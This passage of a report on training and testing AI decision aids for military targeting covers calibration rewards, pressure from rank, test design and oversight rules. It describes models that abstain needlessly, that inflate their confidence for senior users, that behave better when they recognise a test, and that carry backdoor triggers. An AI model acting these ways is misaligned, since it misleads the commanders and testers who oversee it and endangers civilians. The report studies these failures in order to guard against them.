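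The training set needs examples in which the general's rank and impatience don't change the aid's answer, and examples in which a patrol report does, whoever passes it on. It needs both because when Basta and colleagues told Llama to resist unsupported pressure, it also rejected more valid corrections. The set also needs the missile cases. If every urgent question concerned an old barracks, the aid would learn to hold back whenever a question was urgent, and it would hesitate when a ship's crew needed an answer.

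Real message logs would be a poor source for these questions. Officers may well ask most urgently about launchers that turn out to be real, and a model trained on such logs would learn to treat urgency as evidence. This might improve its average accuracy, but any commander could then raise the aid's confidence by insisting. Each combination of rank and deadline should therefore appear as often with military sites as with civilian ones. If launchers are common in an area, the aid should learn this from a figure in the evidence file.

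The reward for confidence could be the one that Damani and colleagues used, minus a penalty for giving different people different figures. Suppose the aid tells the analyst 70% and the general 90%, and the building happens to be military. The ordinary reward is higher for the inflated figure, 0.99 against 0.91, because honesty earns a higher reward only on average over many buildings. The developer could therefore subtract the squared gap between the two figures, here 0.04, whatever the building turns out to be. Calculating this penalty doesn't require knowing the truth, so the developer can apply it to sites that nobody has visited. The penalty can't be used alone, because an aid that always stated 50% would avoid it entirely.

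Basing the reward on a stated probability also reduces the incentive to use the "No Answer" shortcut. An aid that stated 50% for a site it could identify with 95% confidence would receive an average reward of 0.70 instead of 0.90.

A separate score would cover the form of the reply. It would be higher for the two-word version when the captain has 44 seconds and for the four-line version when the officer has two minutes. The aid would lose points for naming a check that can't finish before a genuine deadline, but not for naming one that would overrun an imposed deadline. The aid would get credit for deferring only when the evidence falls short of the force's written standard and a useful check exists.

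### How the training could fail

A model can learn cautious wording without learning when to use it. Ling and colleagues found that models often chose "Unknown" on logic problems that had answers, and traced part of the habit to instruction tuning, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow requests. In the smaller Gemma models they tested, the tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the untuned ones. In about 41% of the cases where a model wrongly chose "Unknown", its written reasoning had already reached the right answer.

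Ling and colleagues suspect that the training examples mix questions that have no answer with questions that are too hard for the model. In both cases the model abstains in the same words and earns the same reward. The categories that Xie and colleagues used would separate the two. An aid could then learn to write "the image is too old" only when a newer image would settle the matter, and "I can't read this image reliably" when a human analyst could read it.

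Later training can also erase the behaviour. In a general reading test, the small model that Zhou and colleagues used originally abstained far too often, with 1,047 needless abstentions, but it also correctly abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions. After reinforcement learning on the easier date questions, needless abstentions fell to 4 and correct ones to 11, even though that training had rewarded abstention on date questions. Larger models may retain the behaviour better.

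Even a short round of extra training can harm a model's other abilities. Damani and colleagues gave one model 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its calibration improved, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, against 50.9% for a model trained without the examples. An armed force that later tunes its aid on new maps, or trains it to refuse less, should include deferral examples in every round of training.

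The hardest choice is who sets the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties in general tests to real harm, because the harm depends on the task and the user. An armed force knows both much better than a test designer, so it should set this penalty along with its written standard of evidence. The developer can leave the choice open by training the aid with many different penalties, each stated in the question.

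Commanders in a hurry should not be able to change that penalty in the chat window. Kalai and colleagues point out that setting the confidence threshold to zero amounts to telling the model to make its best guess even if it is unsure. A general who demands a best guess is therefore setting the penalty for an error to zero, probably without meaning to.

The penalty for deferring needs the same protection. If a force dismissed half its analysts, queues would grow, Saketos and colleagues' rule would lower the threshold, and the aid would settle more questions by itself. The force would then accept weaker evidence for its strikes without anyone having decided that it should.

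## How the behaviour could be tested before and during use

An armed force should test an aid before relying on it, however well the developer has trained it. Tests of the model alone are inexpensive and can cover thousands of cases, but they can't show whether officers make better decisions with its replies. Finding that out requires trials with crews, and then records of how the aid performs in real operations.

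### One file, several askers

The test of the model can use the same design as the training set, with sites the model has never seen. Testers ask about each file repeatedly and change only the deadline, the rank of the person asking and how hard that person insists. They need four measures:

- The *shift in stated confidence* is the difference between the probabilities the aid gives for the same file with and without pressure.
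- The *error rate among answered cases* is the share of its judgements that are wrong. It means little without the share of cases answered, because an aid can avoid errors by deferring on everything difficult.
- *Needless deferrals* are cases in which the aid declines to judge although the evidence meets the force's written standard.
- *Missed faults* are old or contradictory records that the aid relies on without mentioning the problem.

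The results below are invented. Of the 200 files, 120 meet the standard, and testers have planted an old or contradictory record in each of the other 80. The aid has to state how confident it is even when it defers.

| Measure | Analyst, by tomorrow | General, in two minutes, asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 74% | 81% |
| Cases answered | 140 of 200 (70%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
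| Wrong answers | 7 of 140 (5%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |
| Needless deferrals | 12 of 120 (10%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) |
| Missed faults | 16 of 80 (20%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Under pressure the aid answered 40 more questions and made 20 more errors. If its other answers stayed the same, half of the extra ones were wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin. A buyer who looked only at needless deferrals would think that pressure had improved the aid.

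Testers can find out how pressure affected the aid by sorting its 200 replies to the general by stated confidence and counting the errors in the top 140, the number of questions it answered for the analyst. If there are about 7 errors, the aid's stated confidence still identifies its doubtful judgements, and pressure has only made it give more of them. A stricter confidence threshold would then bring the error rate back to 5%. If there are 18, pressure has also made stated confidence a worse guide to which judgements are doubtful, and the aid could get back to 5% only by answering fewer than 140 questions.

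Large rises and falls can cancel out to give a mean shift of zero, so testers should also report the average size of the change, regardless of direction. A model's figures vary between runs, and testers can measure this variation by asking the calm question twice. They should also record the recommended action, because the small model in Guo and Cui's experiment changed its advice while the probability it gave hardly moved.

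The test needs both files that support an answer and files that don't. When Hosseini and colleagues asked whether one item ranked above another in an incomplete set of comparisons, GPT-5.2 tended to stop searching early and conclude that no answer followed. It scored poorly on answerable questions but well on unanswerable ones, so it would have scored highly on a test made up only of the latter. The models also noticed a missing item more easily than they noticed that a complete-looking set of facts didn't support an answer. The faults planted in the test files should therefore include contradictions between documents that all look recent, as well as obvious gaps.

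### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a supplier says that fewer than 5% of the aid's answers are wrong. If the true rate were 5%, the aid could still answer every case in a short test correctly by chance. The probability of this for *n* independent cases is 0.95 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. So 59 answers without an error support the claim with 95% confidence. Stricter claims need many more cases, and a single error raises the number of cases needed by more than half.

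| Claimed error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day, an error rate of 5% means 50 wrong targets and a rate of 0.1% means one. A supplier whose system makes no errors in 100 test cases has shown only that its error rate is probably below 3%.

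Only independent cases count towards the 59 answers needed. Eighteen versions of a question about one barracks help measure the effect of pressure, but they count as one site. Deferrals don't count, so an aid that answers 70% of the time needs about 85 sites to produce 59 answers. A claim about the aid's performance in snow or on radar images needs its own 59 answers.

The cases must also be new to the developer. If an aid fails and the developer adjusts it and retests it on the same files, a perfect score may show only that the adjustment fitted those files. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI systems, requires an independent test set that shares no cases with the training data and that developers never see.

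Somebody must also find out what stands on each test site. At half an hour each, 3,000 sites would take 1,500 hours, or 15 hours for each of a hundred analysts. That workload is manageable, and the force can reuse the set as long as the set stays secret.

### Test cases that resemble the war

Even a large test can mislead if its mix of cases differs from the mix in use. Suppose an aid errs on 2% of sites with current records and 20% of sites with old ones. Its error rate is 3.8% on a test set where 10% of the records are old, but 9.2% on a first-day target list where 40% are old, although the aid hasn't changed. The reliability of its answers depends on the mix of sites, just as the reliability of an alarm depended on the mix of objects for the Patriot crews in 2003.

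A test set that copied the expected mix of cases exactly would contain very few rare ones, such as a clinic inside a former base. Testers can add more of these, report the error rate for each type of case separately, and then weight the rates by how common each type is in the theatre. The manual covers much of this by requiring an independent test set that is "operationally representative" and also contains conditions new to the model.

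The enemy decides how often to use deception, so its base rate is unknown. Suppose the aid is wrong about 3% of ordinary objects and 60% of decoys. If a tenth of the objects are decoys, its overall error rate is about 9%, and if three-tenths are, it is about 20%. Commanders should see the whole range, because choosing a single figure would require knowing the enemy's plans. Decoys are only one method of deception. The manual also requires tests against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to evade recognition, and a force could add a test in which the enemy has listed a barracks online as a school.

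### Right once and right every time

A model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when asked again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in groups of four close variants. One shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those with no steam rising from them.

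On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Each of the five solved every family at least once, so a test that counted the best of several attempts would have shown no weakness. Part of such a drop comes from requiring every answer to be right, since an aid with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent questions gets all four right only 89% of the time.

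The officer asking about the barracks gets one reply, so the relevant measure for that strike is how often the aid is right on a single try. Consistency also matters, because several offices work on the same target. If the intelligence staff and the lawyer word their questions differently and get conflicting answers, at least one of them has been misinformed. Testers can ask about each building several times, changing the order of the documents or the cropping of the image, and pass the aid on that building only if every answer is right.

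Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are also easy for people, found consistent weaknesses too. An aid given ten minutes instead of ten seconds may therefore still miss a fence like the one at Minab. A force should test how well the aid reads images separately from how well it reasons about them, and count how often it misses a fence or playground that a trained analyst finds.

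Neither the 73% nor the error rates show how often an aid will misread a satellite image, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The sample reflects that selection, as does the set of mathematician's conjectures that a model picks for itself.

### Trials with crews

An aid can pass all these tests and still lead to bad decisions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. The experiments with cadets and trainees tested machine advice, but nobody has published a comparison of the three replies among officers under time pressure.

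A trial would use people who do this work, in a simulated headquarters with real time limits. Organisers would randomly assign whole crews to an aid that gives its best guess, one that states its uncertainty, or one that defers. All three versions should run on the same model and make the same errors, so that only the reply differs. Each crew should keep one version throughout, because people learn from an aid's record. Organisers should tell each crew afterwards which of its targets were wrong. A few targets on the list should have genuine deadlines.

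Organisers would plant errors at a realistic rate. Suppose each officer reviews 40 targets, four of them wrong. If all decisions were independent, each group would need to review about 80 wrong targets for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share approved. But an officer who approves one wrong target is more likely to approve others. Allowing for a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions raises the number to about 125, which requires 32 officers in each of three groups, or 96 in all. This size is practical, since the West Point experiment had 236 cadets, though experienced targeting staff are harder to spare than cadets.

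The main outcome should be decision quality. Suppose each group reviews 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. The table uses the captain's weights (4 for striking a wrong target and 1 for sparing a sound one), plus 0.05 for the delay from each check. Its figures are invented, and the groups could rank in any order in a real trial.

| Reply | Wrong targets struck | Sound targets spared | Checks ordered | Total loss |
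|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 60 | 20 | 50 | 262.5 |
| Stated uncertainty | 35 | 30 | 200 | 180 |
| Deferral | 25 | 90 | 350 | 207.5 |

Stated uncertainty does best when striking a wrong target counts as 4. If it counts as 20, the loss rises to 740 for stated uncertainty and 607.5 for deferral, so deferral does best. The force therefore has to fix the weights before the trial, or its staff can choose them afterwards to favour the version they already like.

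The trial should count the planted errors that officers catch. Asking officers which version they trust would not measure this, because people may prefer a false answer to a deferral, as in Nahar and colleagues' study. The manual lists both confidence between the user and the system and the user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour as things to evaluate. The second is closer to what the trial should measure, and the error count measures it directly.

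### Logs, later checks and suspension

Once the aid is in use, the software should save every question and reply, the evidence behind the reply and the model version. It should also record each warning, who overrode it and why. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require such logs, along with the model's written reasoning in a form people can read.

The number of overrides is hard to interpret until someone checks what the targets were. Suppose commanders override 90 of 100 warnings. If later checks find that 30 of those 90 targets were wrong, the commanders are ignoring good warnings. If only one was wrong, the aid warns too readily, and the commanders may have been right.

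These checks should cover a random sample of all the aid's answers, including those about sites that nobody attacked. Damage assessments cover only what was hit, so they would miss a launcher that was left alone because the aid had called it a lorry.

A force can then decide in advance how many errors would lead it to suspend the aid. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 5% and checks 60 random answers a week, which should turn up about three errors. It might suspend the aid if it finds eight or more errors in a week. If the true rate were still 5%, that would happen by chance in about one week in a hundred. If the rate had tripled to 15%, the chance of suspension would be about 70% in the first week and more than 90% within two weeks.

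Some events are serious enough to require action before the next weekly count. If a strike on a school is confirmed, the aid should be suspended at once for similar targets. Captured decoys or a change of sensor should prompt a new test, since the old reliability table may no longer be accurate.

Suspending the aid could mean returning it to an earlier version or a safer mode rather than switching everything off, and the manual calls for ways to do both. For planned strikes, the safer mode could show the evidence without a judgement. A ship's crew would need the earlier version, because an empty screen is dangerous when a missile is 44 seconds away. Somebody outside the command should decide whether to suspend the aid, because the command's superiors grade it on speed. CSET suggests giving units a responsible-AI officer who reports incidents to a higher authority, and certifying the units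 regularly.

### When a model recognises a test

All the tests assume that the aid will behave in war as it does in testing. A capable language model can sometimes tell that a question is part of a test, and may then answer more carefully than usual. The clues might include an invented place name, an unusually tidy file or a general who asks about the same barracks as the previous analyst. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a worse case in which an enemy has tampered with a model so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears in operations. They cite research suggesting that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including deliberate attacks by friendly testers.

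Testers can treat cues that the aid is being tested as another kind of pressure on its answers. They give it the same file twice, once with a note saying it is an exercise and once with a note saying it is a live operation, and measure how much the answers change. A large change is a bad sign, but a small one proves little, because the aid may have disregarded both notes.

Old operational questions make better test material than invented ones because they have the spelling mistakes and missing pages of real work. A force can replay them in a separate copy of the software and compare the replies with what later checks found. It can also slip test files into the daily workload, as long as a block keeps them off the strike list.

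Testers can also use the logs to compare how often the aid defers in tests and in use. If it defers on 30% of old records in tests but on only 12% of similar ones in use, the live cases may be easier, or the aid may be behaving better when it suspects a test. Running the live files through the test setup would help to separate the two explanations. None of these methods can rule out a trigger nobody has thought of, which is another reason to keep a control such as the block outside the model.

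### What the rules require

*DoD Manual 5000.101* applies more widely than Directive 3000.09, because it defines an AI-enabled system to include any software that uses AI. It requires plans for evaluating people and machine together and for monitoring the system in use, as well as timely detection of changes in the data. But it excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so as written it can cover the vision model that draws yellow boxes in Maven but not yet the language model that writes the reply to the officer.

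Congress has ordered broader assessments, on a slow timetable. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of all major systems by January 2028. The act sets no minimum level of performance. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so an aid built for a few targeting cells could escape compulsory assessment even if strikes depended on its answers. Separate sections cover intelligence agencies, including the DIA, which holds target data. According to Lawfare, these agencies must track how effective and safe their AI systems are, and the intelligence community must set testing standards according to risk.

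NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, which its members adopted in 2021, are also general. They call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life but don't set an error rate or prescribe a test.

The Pentagon may lack the staff to carry out its own requirements. In 2025 Hegseth ordered its independent testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 by that September. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It described this as a risk and did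 not identify any faulty weapon that had escaped detection.

The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI has a similar shortage. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan were incomplete in April. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use each, and three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten cases are too few to represent all 378, but a force that doesn't monitor outputs can't apply any rule for suspending use.

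Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that a Senate bill from October 2026 would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon about worrying model behaviour within seven days of judging it material. Expressing more confidence to generals than to other users might well count as such behaviour. The bill is only a proposal, and suppliers could report only behaviour they had looked for.

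New models also arrive faster than the Pentagon can run full trials. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* says Hegseth's orders of January 2026 include a "model parity" requirement, which aims to bring the latest commercial models into military use within 30 days of release. Software can repeat the matched test on thousands of stored files within days, but organisers would struggle to gather 96 officers every month for the crew trial. A workable rule would be to keep the old model in the targeting software until the new one passes the matched test, and to repeat the crew trial when the new model's replies differ enough to change what officers do.
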